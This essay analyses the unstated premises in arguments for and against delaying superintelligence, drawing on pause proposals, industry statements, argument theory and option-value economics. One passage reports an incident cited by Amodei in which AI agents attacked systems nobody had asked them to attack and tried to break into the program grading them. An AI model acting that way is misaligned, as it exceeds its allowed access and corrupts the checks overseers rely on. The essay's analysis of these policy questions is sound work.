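# Unstated premises in arguments for delaying transformative technology projects

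## What arguments for delay say and where they are being made

A transformative technology project tries to build a technology that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The main current example is the race among a few companies to build what researchers call superintelligence, which is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Many people who fear what such a project might do want it delayed or slowed until somebody knows how to do it safely, rather than abandoned.

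Arguments for delay tend to be mostly about the danger. A danger alone is no reason to wait, because if waiting changes nothing, the danger will be just as large next year. The argument also needs claims that connect the danger to the recommendation, and authors often leave these out. Such claims are unstated premises, meaning that the argument needs them for its conclusion to follow but does not state them. Opponents of delay also leave premises out.

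### Moratorium, pacing and ban

Delay is any deliberate postponement of a transformative technology project, and people who ask for it can mean different things. A moratorium, or pause, is a complete stop to a defined activity, for a fixed or open period. The activity may be narrow. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, while training of other systems could continue.

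Pacing means slowing the most advanced development without stopping it, for instance by having outsiders check each new model before its developer builds a stronger one. It can be hard to distinguish from a moratorium, since a company that waits three months for the check has paused during that time. A permanent ban is not strictly a delay, because its supporters don't expect the project to resume. Instead of explaining what the waiting time is for, they have to explain why nothing anyone might learn later could make the project acceptable.

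The usual argument for delay is that a technology may do grave harm, that nobody yet knows how grave or how to prevent it, and that scientists should therefore stop until somebody does. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues made this argument in a July 1974 letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. They worried that bacteria with, say, a new resistance to antibiotics might escape and spread. They asked biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards better or found a way to contain them, and the voluntary halt lasted until a conference the following year. Berg's group said what would end the halt, which not everyone who now wants to delay AI does.

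### Who wants to delay AI, and how

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, make the most sweeping demand, a worldwide ban of unlimited duration. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they argue, as The Decoder reported, that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. On the book's website, under the heading *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they base their case on how little anyone understands the machines companies are building. They accept that a treaty would need real monitoring and strict enforcement, and they cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

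In November 2025, MIRI staff drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which governments would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research. MIRI's *Summary* describes each of the draft's fifteen articles. Signatories may not build superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction work toward it. They may impose sanctions on others who try and, if other methods fail, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. The word "premature" in the title implies that building superintelligence could one day stop being premature, which makes the proposal an open-ended moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

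A bill to permanently ban superintelligence reached the US Congress on September 23, 2026. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that it would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

Employees of the leading AI companies have asked for much less. Their short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was published on July 28, 2026, and had 1,324 signatures according to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems. If that speeds progress up enough, they write, capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the result.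 Society may then need more time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and political tools.

The 1,324 signatories can't all be counted as supporters of a delay now, because the request is for a means of slowing development, and a person can want that without wanting to use it today. The signatories differ on this point. In comments attached to their signatures, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, writes of a "possible need" for coordination, while Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

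The most detailed plan for a delay of definite length also appeared in July 2026. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and things go very badly. The new scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040.

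The plan starts with a moratorium and then moves to pacing. According to the forum post *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two governments first declare what computing infrastructure they have, and then the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Inspectors would probably check that chips are only running existing models. Negotiations follow, then roughly a decade of slower development in the open. Rodriguez and Cox, in their write-up of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe this decade as time to solve alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and to keep power from collecting in a few hands. Even at this slower pace, average real wealth grows about two-hundredfold during the 2030s in the project's own economic model.

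Kokotajlo's team considered a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S, and rejected it for two reasons. They expect such a pause to collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, possibly in a worse political climate. They also think a secret project becomes more likely the longer the pause lasts. Both objections concern whether a delay can hold, not how dangerous superintelligence is, so people who agree almost entirely about the danger can still make incompatible proposals.

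A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* admired the scenario but thought it took for granted that by 2028 political leaders would share its view of AI as a race to superintelligence, inseparable from relations with China. Without that view, the commenter argued, no politician would have a reason to make the deal the plan calls for. The point seems fair. The plan describes its technical and diplomatic steps in great detail, and it depends on this assumption as much as on any of them.

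### The company heads

Until 2026, the chief executives of the leading AI companies mostly warned about AI while accelerating its development, but their public position shifted that summer. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development (Quartz, 2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

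On September 12 Amodei published an essay, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

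Amodei's plan has three parts. Each company would admit outside evaluators, who would work on its premises with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training, and hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Anthropic commits on its own only to admitting the evaluators. The limits on speed depend on agreement from other companies and, in part, from governments.

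Other executives have backed the idea with varying firmness. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected their statements for the Associated Press in mid-September:

- Altman wants progress to be "slower than it otherwise could be" but still rapid, and OpenAI has also agreed to embedded evaluators.
- Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called Amodei's direction correct and has proposed a standards body, with industry money, to test frontier models.
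- Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and wants competitors to test one another's models.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it in the hands of a few laboratories.

The worth of these statements is open to doubt. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a New York state legislator pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Admitting evaluators is a real concession because it gives outsiders a way to catch a company breaking its word, but it isn't a delay.

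### The opponents

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects a coordinated slowdown but not caution. In the statements that Huamani collected, he says that every laboratory has both the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it can train models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. He still held this view on September 26, when Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported his argument that a company with safety concerns can pause by itself and that customers will push it to be safe. This contradicts the employees' statement, signed by Meta AI's chief scientist, which holds that a company that slows down alone will lose out to its competitors. Zuckerberg's claim that a company will suffer in the market if it fails to slow down when it should assumes that harm will appear early enough, and fall on the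 company responsible, for customers and courts to react. That might happen with a faulty product, but it could not happen after a catastrophe that left no customers or courts.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train these models, goes further and says that market forces make new laws unnecessary. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies should "run as fast as they can."

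President Trump's objection is about China. On September 13 he told reporters that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, without explaining how. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, estimated that the United States leads by only six to nine months and said it could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If Sacks is right, even the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two" would use up the lead unless China slows as well.

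No government had imposed a delay by late September 2026. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) reported that Congress was divided and inactive and that China was following its own course on AI rules. Garekar judged major safety laws or global cooperation unlikely before a serious accident. At the United Nations that month, some world leaders called for reining in the AI race. Aguirre (2026), replying for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed calls for pacing but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

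### Two kinds of risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates two kinds of risk that delay affects in opposite ways, but people on both sides of the debate speak of "the risk" as if there were only one.

State risk grows the longer someone stays in a given situation. For example, if a family lives near a volcano that has a 1 percent chance of a deadly eruption each year, its risk is about 10 percent over ten years and about 40 percent over fifty. The family can reduce that risk only by leaving sooner or making the place safer.

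Step risk, also called transition risk, comes from making a particular advance. It is like the danger of crossing a busy road, which depends on the traffic and on how carefully the walker looks. Waiting an hour on the curb makes the crossing safer only if the traffic thins out or the walker uses the time to find a better place to cross.

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly fear a step risk, since the danger comes with building the first superintelligence. Nuclear war is a state risk, which keeps accumulating whether or not anyone builds AI. Some dangers from AI are also state risks, because once capable agents are in wide use, someone may use them for an attack in any given year. Delay postpones a step risk and lowers it only if people use the time well. It also lengthens exposure to any state risks the new technology would have reduced.

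Arguments for delay therefore need more than a danger. They tend to assume five things:

1. Future capability: after the wait, people will be better able to make the project safe than they are now.
2. Cost: whatever the world gives up in the meantime, including cures that come too late for some patients, is a price worth paying.
3. Risk while waiting: the period of delay won't bring dangers of its own that cancel the gain.
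4. Compliance: rivals will wait too, or at least won't overtake those who do.
5. An end to the delay: at some point somebody will be able to lift it, and will have good grounds for doing so.

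## Writing the argument out in full to find what it assumes

A reader can find those five assumptions, and any others, by writing down the argument's stated reasons and conclusion and then looking for a possible situation in which every reason is true but the conclusion is false. The reader adds a premise that rules that situation out, and repeats the search until no such situation is left.

### From one premise to eight

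The simplest argument for delay is "this technology is dangerous now, so we should wait." This fails if engineers can only learn to make the technology safe by building it, because waiting would then achieve nothing. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people will be able to build the technology more safely after the wait.

Even if safer methods will be developed during the delay, they will arrive too late to help if a less careful rival finishes the project first. The argument must therefore assume that no such rival will. Even if every rival waits, the agency enforcing the delay may never lift it. That would amount to giving the project up, which may be far worse than postponing it, so the argument must also assume that the delay will end.

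A delay can do more harm than good even if each of its harms is smaller than its gain, because the harms add up. Suppose a five-year wait would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 4 percent, a gain of six points. Suppose also that getting the technology's benefits late is as bad as four points of risk, and that the wait adds three points of risk from other sources. Together, the harms come to seven points, which is more than the gain. With the late benefits counted as four points, the delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than two points of risk from other sources.

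Two gaps remain. Waiting might beat going ahead and still lose to something else, such as going ahead with stricter precautions or waiting half as long. And "waiting would be better" is a statement about outcomes, while "we should wait" is a statement about what to do, so something has to connect them. The full argument, for a delay of some length T, runs like this:

1. Danger: going ahead now would carry a substantial risk of grave harm.
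2. Future capability: after a wait of length T, people would be able to carry out the project at a much lower risk.
3. Compliance: rivals would wait too, or at least would not finish first.
4. An end to the delay: after T, somebody would be able to lift the delay and would have good grounds for doing so.
5. Cost: what people lose by getting the benefits late is worth less than the reduction in risk.
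6. Risk while waiting: any dangers that the wait adds or prolongs are smaller than what remains of the gain after that cost.
7. Alternatives: no other course open to the same people would do better.
8. Principle: people should take the course that does best on balance.

Therefore, we should wait for a time T.

The bare argument includes only the danger. Although it looks harmless, the unstated principle of doing what is "best on balance" leaves plenty to argue about, including whether people who haven't been born yet count.

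All the premises have to hold for the same length of delay, T, which is easy to overlook. Thirty years might well be enough to learn how to build a superintelligence safely, and governments might well keep an agreement for six months. But an author who assumes thirty years for the first premise and six months for the second hasn't shown that any single delay satisfies both.

### What an argument needs and what its author believes

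People routinely leave premises out of their arguments, so a gap in an argument for delay is no sign of bad faith. In *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, the philosopher David Hitchcock reports on samples of arguments from scholarly books and calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6 percent of the scholarly arguments and 7.7 percent of the spoken ones.

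In 1982 the philosopher Robert Ennis sorted implicit assumptions into three types, which Hitchcock summarizes. Back-ups support a stated premise. In the case of AI, the claim that nobody fully understands today's systems is a back-up for the danger premise. Presuppositions have to be true for a premise to make sense, such as the assumption that there is an identifiable project somebody could postpone. Gap-fillers connect the premises to the conclusion, such as the claim that safety researchers would make good use of a pause. Only gap-fillers count as unstated premises here.

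Ennis also distinguished needed assumptions from used ones. Michael Burke explains in *Unstated Premises* (1985) that a needed assumption is one without which the argument would not be a good one. A used assumption is one the person making the argument actually relied on, perhaps without noticing. Studying the argument is enough to find the needed assumptions, but identifying the used ones takes evidence about what that person was thinking.

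People signed the few sentences of "Pacing the Frontier" for different reasons, so asking what the signatories believe won't settle what the letter assumes. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes wants the option of a slowdown until somebody can test whether an AI will keep behaving well "when it matters." Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes, not individual laboratories, to set the pace. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

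Often several premises would fill the same gap. Ennis recommended choosing the most plausible, because it isn't fair to add a doubtful claim to an argument when a better one would complete it. This is a version of the principle of charity, the rule that a critic should read an argument in its strongest reasonable form.

Burke found a problem with choosing the most plausible premise to fill a gap in an argument. A claim is at least as likely to be true as any claim it follows from, so the most plausible premise that fills the gap is always the one that claims least. In the bare argument for delay, that premise is "if this technology is dangerous now, we should wait." Adding this premise completes the argument only by repeating it, so anyone who doubted the argument will doubt the premise for the same reasons.

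Burke advises naming an unstated premise only when you accept it yourself, because it then helps show an audience why the argument works. If you can't find one you accept, Burke recommends criticizing the step from reasons to conclusion directly, by pointing to something implausible that it depends on. This advice makes little difference to someone judging a policy, who has to ask either way whether the extra time would make the project safer. But it does help critics avoid attributing claims to opponents that they didn't make.

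Reading an argument charitably can also distort it. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier warns that critics tend to rebuild an argument until it is as clear and convincing as they would like, and then mistake the result for the original. How much to rebuild depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to support a delay should build the best case available, even if no one has made it, but judging whether Amodei argued well requires staying close to what he wrote.

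The list of premises also has to stop somewhere. Govier recalls Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts some premises and accepts that a conclusion follows from them, but won't draw the conclusion until the claim that it follows is written down as a further premise. The tortoise then demands another premise to cover the new step, and so on forever. It is sensible to stop when nobody in the dispute would doubt the next premise.

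Hitchcock goes further and thinks that in general no premise is missing. Instead, people reason by a general rule, and a critic should ask whether the rule holds in imaginary cases as well as real ones. For the bare argument, the rule would be something like "whenever a technology is dangerous, people should wait to use it." A somewhat risky vaccine in the middle of a deadly epidemic is a counterexample, because waiting would kill more people than the vaccine. Anyone explaining why the vaccine is different has to consider again what delay would lose and how risky waiting is, so the disagreement over whether a premise is missing matters less in practice than in logic.

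Leaving a premise unstated can also give a speaker a tactical advantage. Macagno and Damele (2013), in *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises*, argue that a speaker who takes a claim for granted shifts the burden of proof onto the hearer, who has to show that the claim is unacceptable. Someone who says "we need more time" without saying what for leaves doubters to prove that more time wouldn't help. Asking that person to write the premise down returns the burden of proof to them.

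### Two ways to supply the wrong premise

One common mistake is to supply a premise stronger than the argument needs. Hitchcock gives the example of people who say that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. Their argument needs only a rule about recreational drugs, but a critic could take it to assume that anything no more dangerous than a legal activity should be legal. The critic could then object that going without a seat belt is no more dangerous than hang gliding, and nobody thinks that this settles the law on seat belts. That objection doesn't apply to the narrower rule about drugs.

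Critics of delay make the same mistake if they assume its supporters rely on the rule that nobody may use a technology until someone has proved it safe. That rule is easy to refute, because it would have ruled out cars and surgery. In 1974, Berg and his colleagues needed only the much narrower claim that biologists could assess or contain the hazards of certain experiments soon enough to justify putting those experiments off. If a critic can refute the broad rule but can say of the narrow claim only that nobody has supported it, then by Burke's reasoning the critic should reach the milder verdict that the argument rests on an unsupported claim rather than a false one.

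The other mistake is to supply a premise that nobody holds. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the letter mentioned a long-held belief that pausing AI development would give China an advantage. Using this belief as an objection to the letter supplies the premise that the United States would slow down alone. The signatories reject that premise, which is why they ask for an international effort. A better objection is that China would refuse an agreement or cheat on it. This challenges the compliance premise, which any actual slowdown would need.

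Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, complains that many opponents show a similar confusion by ignoring the distinction between preparing to slow AI down and slowing it down now.

### What the Institute for Progress found in the letter

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, did to "Pacing the Frontier" roughly what the procedure above recommends. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, noted that the signatories gave no specific justification for their views, and split the letter into three claims:

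1. The leading AI companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.
2. Automating it would pose serious risks.
3. Building the option to "pace" development is a good way to address those risks.

They judged that the claim about automation was uncertain but had some empirical support. The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement in performance, against 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. In a simple forecasting model from METR, which evaluates AI systems, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. It was less clear whether any of this was already speeding up AI progress in general. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a faster trend since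 its Mythos models, while the research group Epoch AI found no recent speedup as of August.

Fist and colleagues thought the evidence on the risks was too thin for a firm judgment, but they found three dangers plausible if automation greatly speeds up progress. New capabilities could help attackers before defenders can respond, which worries the researchers most in biology. AI systems could advance faster than the methods companies use to monitor and control them. The leading company could also gain a great deal of power by keeping much stronger models for itself than anyone else has.

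They thought the merits of pacing depend on how governments do it. They called the term vague and warned that a slowdown could mean less economic growth and fewer new cures. But they argued that having no plan could be worse, because a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers. They would begin pacing only if automated research crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

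These verdicts seem reasonable, but Fist and colleagues slightly overstate the claim about automation. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research," which Fist and colleagues turned into the claim that the companies *are* close to *fully* automating it. The argument doesn't need a premise that strong. The request makes sense if there is just a fair chance that automation will arrive before anyone has the tools to slow it down, and that is much easier to support.

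A bigger problem is that calling the option to pace "a good way" to address the risks assumes most of the numbered argument, including the premise that the time would produce safety. Fist and colleagues say that researchers and computing power diverted from automation could go toward making AI safer or society more resilient, but they don't estimate how much safety this would add. Nate Soares, who wants a far longer delay than they do, questioned the same premise. In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, he asked of the letter's hopes for stronger oversight, "how does it solve the problem?"

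The three claims also leave out rivals. Fist and colleagues see that problem, since they want policies that don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, and they recommend work on verification technology. But they never list as premises, or assess, the claims that rivals would go along and that someone can build the necessary tools in time. They ask how long policymakers have to decide, and leave the question open.

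Another unstated premise is that whoever has the power to slow down dangerous AI will use it well. The same power could be used to hold back a competitor, or to keep everyone slow after the danger has passed. Fist and colleagues have noticed this premise too, since they warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. None of the three claims covers how a slowdown would end.

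The letter asks for the option to slow down, which in one respect takes less to justify than delay itself. The signatories have to show only that a slowdown might be worthwhile, and that preparing for one would take few enough resources to be worth doing anyway. Dean Ball of OpenAI took this position when he signed, writing that he doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan.

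### The argument against delay

The bare argument on the other side is "delay costs lives, so we should go ahead," and it breaks just as easily. New medicines might spend years in clinical trials whatever happened to AI, in which case a short delay in AI would cost few lives. Or a technology might save a million people a year and carry a large risk of killing everyone. It's also possible that going ahead would lead to an accident, after which alarmed governments would stop the project for decades. Ruling out such cases gives a list about as long as the one for delay:

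1. Lives lost: each year of delay costs lives that the technology would have saved.
2. Delivery: the benefits would reach people soon after the technology was ready, so that nothing else would hold them up for as long as the delay.
3. No substitute: existing or safer technology could not save most of the same people.
4. Acceptable danger: going ahead now would not be expected to cost more lives than it saved.
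5. Little to gain by waiting: a delay would not reduce the danger by enough to make up for the lives it cost.
6. No backlash: going ahead would not provoke a longer or worse delay later.
7. Principle: people should take the course that saves the most lives.

Therefore, we should go ahead now.

The argument needs more than the premise of "acceptable danger," which shows only that going ahead is better than never building the technology. Somebody who accepts it could think that waiting three years would be better still. The premise about substitutes is also open to challenge. Fist and colleagues see huge value in spreading existing AI capabilities more widely, and a slowdown at the frontier need not prevent that.

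Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk and works at Anthropic, thinks opponents of restraint often avoid the central point, which is that safety work takes time and there may not be enough time to do it. He argues that someone who admits humanity might survive only by slowing AI down, but still opposes slowing it down, is in effect planning to die if slowing down proves necessary.

That is a little hasty, because an opponent may believe that no real government would manage a slowdown that worked, in which case opposing one changes nothing. Carlsmith says the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice. He worries that international restraint would concentrate power or let authoritarian regimes gain ground, and that a delay would create an overhang, a stock of unused inputs such as computing power that allows a sudden jump when the delay ends. Few advocates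 on either side list so many of the premises that could undermine their own case, but he still supports building the means to slow down.

Refuting one of these arguments doesn't prove the other. If rivals would never comply with a delay, the argument for delay fails, but the argument for going ahead still needs the premise that the danger is acceptable.

### The reversal test

Even when every premise is written down, people may judge the premises in a way that favors the status quo. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a check for this in debates about human enhancement, using a safe way of raising intelligence as its main example. If someone thinks raising intelligence would be bad, the check is to ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one. They need to give a reason for this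 claim, because very few of the possible levels can be the best, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were among them.

For AI, the variable is the speed of development. Anyone who opposes slowing down should say whether speeding up would be better. Jensen Huang, who wants companies to run as fast as they can, would presumably say yes, so the test gives no reason to suspect him of this particular bias. Someone who thinks both slower and faster would be worse has a harder case to make, because they have to explain why competition among a few companies, none of which chose the overall speed, happened to produce the right one.

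A similar question works on supporters of delay, though it tests their proposal rather than an attachment to the present. If slower is better, would slower still be better? If not, why is the proposed speed right? Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that slower is better, all the way to a complete stop. *AI 2040* can't, but it doubts that a much longer pause would hold, so its preference for ten years depends heavily on compliance. Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two, would have to explain why five wouldn't be better. If his answer is that competition allows no more, then his figure also comes from the compliance premise and is little evidence of how much time safety research needs.

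The test only shifts the burden of proof, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet that burden. It applies only to things that come in degrees, such as speed, and not to whether a treaty is in force. Changing course can also have drawbacks of its own. If the only way to change the speed were an expensive inspection system that might fail, a government might reasonably keep a speed it would never have chosen.

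With AI, it is also hard to say what the status quo is. If AI systems do more and more of the research, development speeds up under current policy, and keeping today's speed would take a new policy. Fist and colleagues point out that even a deliberately paced form of automated research might improve AI much faster than happens now. Two people can therefore both claim to defend the status quo when one wants to keep the present speed and the other wants to keep the present rules.

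The reversal test can expose a suspicious preference, but the premises themselves need evidence. These are the questions to put to them:

| Argument | Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| For delay | Danger | How likely is grave harm if the project goes ahead now, and how does anyone know? |
| For delay | Future capability | What will people be able to do after the wait that they can't do now, and could they learn it with the project stopped? |
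| For delay | Compliance | Who else could finish the project, how soon, and who would notice if they broke an agreement? |
| For delay | An end to the delay | Who can lift the delay, and what date or finding would lead them to do it? |
| For delay | Cost | Who loses what for each year of waiting? |
| For delay | Risk while waiting | Which dangers continue or grow during the wait, and would the technology have reduced them? |
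| For delay | Alternatives | Would stricter precautions, or a wait of a different length, do better? |
| Against delay | Lives lost | How many people would the technology save each year, and on what evidence? |
| Against delay | Delivery | What else would hold the benefits up, and for how long? |
| Against delay | No substitute | How many of the same people could existing or safer technology save? |
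| Against delay | Acceptable danger | How many lives does going ahead put at risk, and could anyone correct a serious mistake afterward? |
| Against delay | Little to gain by waiting | How much would the danger fall with each year of delay? |
| Against delay | No backlash | What would governments do after a serious accident? |
| Both | Principle | Whose gains and losses count, and how much? |

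## Testing whether waiting will bring the knowledge that makes the project safer

Supporters of delay assume that people will be able to carry out the project more safely later than they can now. Researchers will usually know more in five years, but they might learn nothing about the danger in question, or learn about it only because somebody carried on building. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when it is worth waiting for knowledge, and their answer depends on where the knowledge comes from.

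### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists' standard example is a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows fairly well what the farmland would produce but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species there. Once it clears the forest, it can't undo the decision. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would multiply each possible value of the forest by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with the value of the crops.

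Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that uncertainty of this kind can make an irreversible project worth less than such an analysis suggests. Another economist, Claude Henry, published a similar result the same year. The ordinary analysis leaves out the possibility of deciding later. If a government keeps the forest this year, it can still clear it next year, after biologists have reported, but it can't undo the clearing if it goes ahead now. Option value is the extra value of keeping that choice open until more is known.

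Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that fits any irreversible project. Let B be the later benefit of having the project and N the later benefit of not having it, both uncertain today. Then:

option value = E[max(B, N)] − max(E[B], E[N])

E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The term before the minus sign is the expected result of learning the truth and then choosing the better course. The term after it is the expected result of choosing before learning the truth. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the truth can ignore it and do what they would have done without it.

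The formula also applies to ordinary business decisions, such as whether to build a factory. Even if the factory looks profitable today, the firm may do better to wait a year and see whether the price of its product rises or falls. But as Fisher points out, the option to postpone has value only because the firm is assumed to learn something by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delaying a public decision gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. The firm will certainly learn next year's price from the market, but nobody can look up how safe a superintelligence would be, so anyone arguing for delaying AI has to explain how people would find out.

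Going ahead can be better than waiting even when the option value is large. Waiting forgoes whatever the project would have earned in the meantime, and that loss can be larger than the option value. Fisher and Hanemann wrote *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) partly to correct the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused option value with the net advantage of waiting.

Economists have few estimates of how large option values are in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right, such as the forest's worth to the rest of the world. It also cites Wesseler, who suggested in 2000 that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive option value.

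### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 0.8 probability of turning out well and a 0.2 probability of turning out badly. Building it now is worth +100 in the good case and −400 in the bad one. The expected value of building now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, which is no better than giving up the project.

Now suppose that waiting one period reveals which case is true, and that the delay shrinks the gain from 100 to 90. The builders go ahead only if the news is good, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72.

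If waiting has only a 50 percent chance of revealing the truth, its value drops to 36. When the builders learn nothing, going ahead is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 400 = −8, so they do better to drop the project and get 0.

A careless rival might also finish first. Suppose this outcome is worth −50, because the rival's version is more dangerous. If r is the chance that it happens, waiting is worth 36 × (1 − r) − 50 × r. Building now is worth zero, so waiting is the worse choice once r passes about 42 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other chances of learning the truth.

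| Chance that waiting reveals the truth | Value of waiting if there is no rival | Chance of a rival building first above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 59% |
| 50% | 36 | 42% |
| 25% | 18 | 26% |
| 10% | 7.2 | 13% |

The limit depends heavily on how bad the rival's success would be. If that success were worth −400 instead of −50, the limit for a wait with a 50 percent chance of revealing the truth would be about 8 percent.

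Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how likely a bad outcome is. If the chance were only 1 percent, building now would be worth 95 and waiting would be worth 89.1, even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth. The option value would still be 4, but the delay would reduce the expected gains by 9.9. With these stakes, a wait that is sure to reveal the truth is better than building now only if the chance of a bad outcome is above about 2.4 percent.

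The value of waiting is also limited. *Information and the concept of option value*, a 1989 paper by Michael Hanemann, shows that option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. In the example, the project would be worth 80 if someone could reveal the truth today, so waiting for the truth can't be worth more than 80.

In all these cases, the gain from waiting comes from dropping the project after bad news. If the builders would go ahead regardless, waiting is worth −8, which is worse than building immediately. This is a problem for anyone who wants to pause AI to find out whether it is dangerous but can't name a finding that would make companies or governments hold back.

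Most people who want to delay AI hope researchers will make a bad outcome less likely, not just learn more about the risk. Suppose that waiting reveals nothing about which case is true, but safety research cuts the chance of a bad outcome from 20 percent to 10 percent. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 400 = 41. If the research cuts the chance only to 19 percent, waiting is worth −3.1. The break-even point is about 18.4 percent, so the research has to remove at least 1.6 percentage points of risk to make up for delaying the benefits. Someone arguing for delay therefore has to show that waiting would reduce the risk by at least some minimum amount, but not that it would make the technology perfectly safe.

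### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge about the forest would arrive whether or not anyone cleared it. Later work often kept this assumption. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) proposed a much more general model, in which the prospect of better information gives people a reason to keep their choices flexible. Graham-Tomasi noted that in this model, too, the information doesn't depend on what the decision-maker does.

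Sometimes the knowledge does depend on the project going ahead. Freeman pointed out in 1984 that people may be able to learn what a development does only by undertaking some of it. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this and agreed that it strengthens the case for some development. They called learning independent if it happens whether or not the project goes on, and dependent if it happens only because the project goes on. This report calls the first kind learning by waiting and the second learning by doing.

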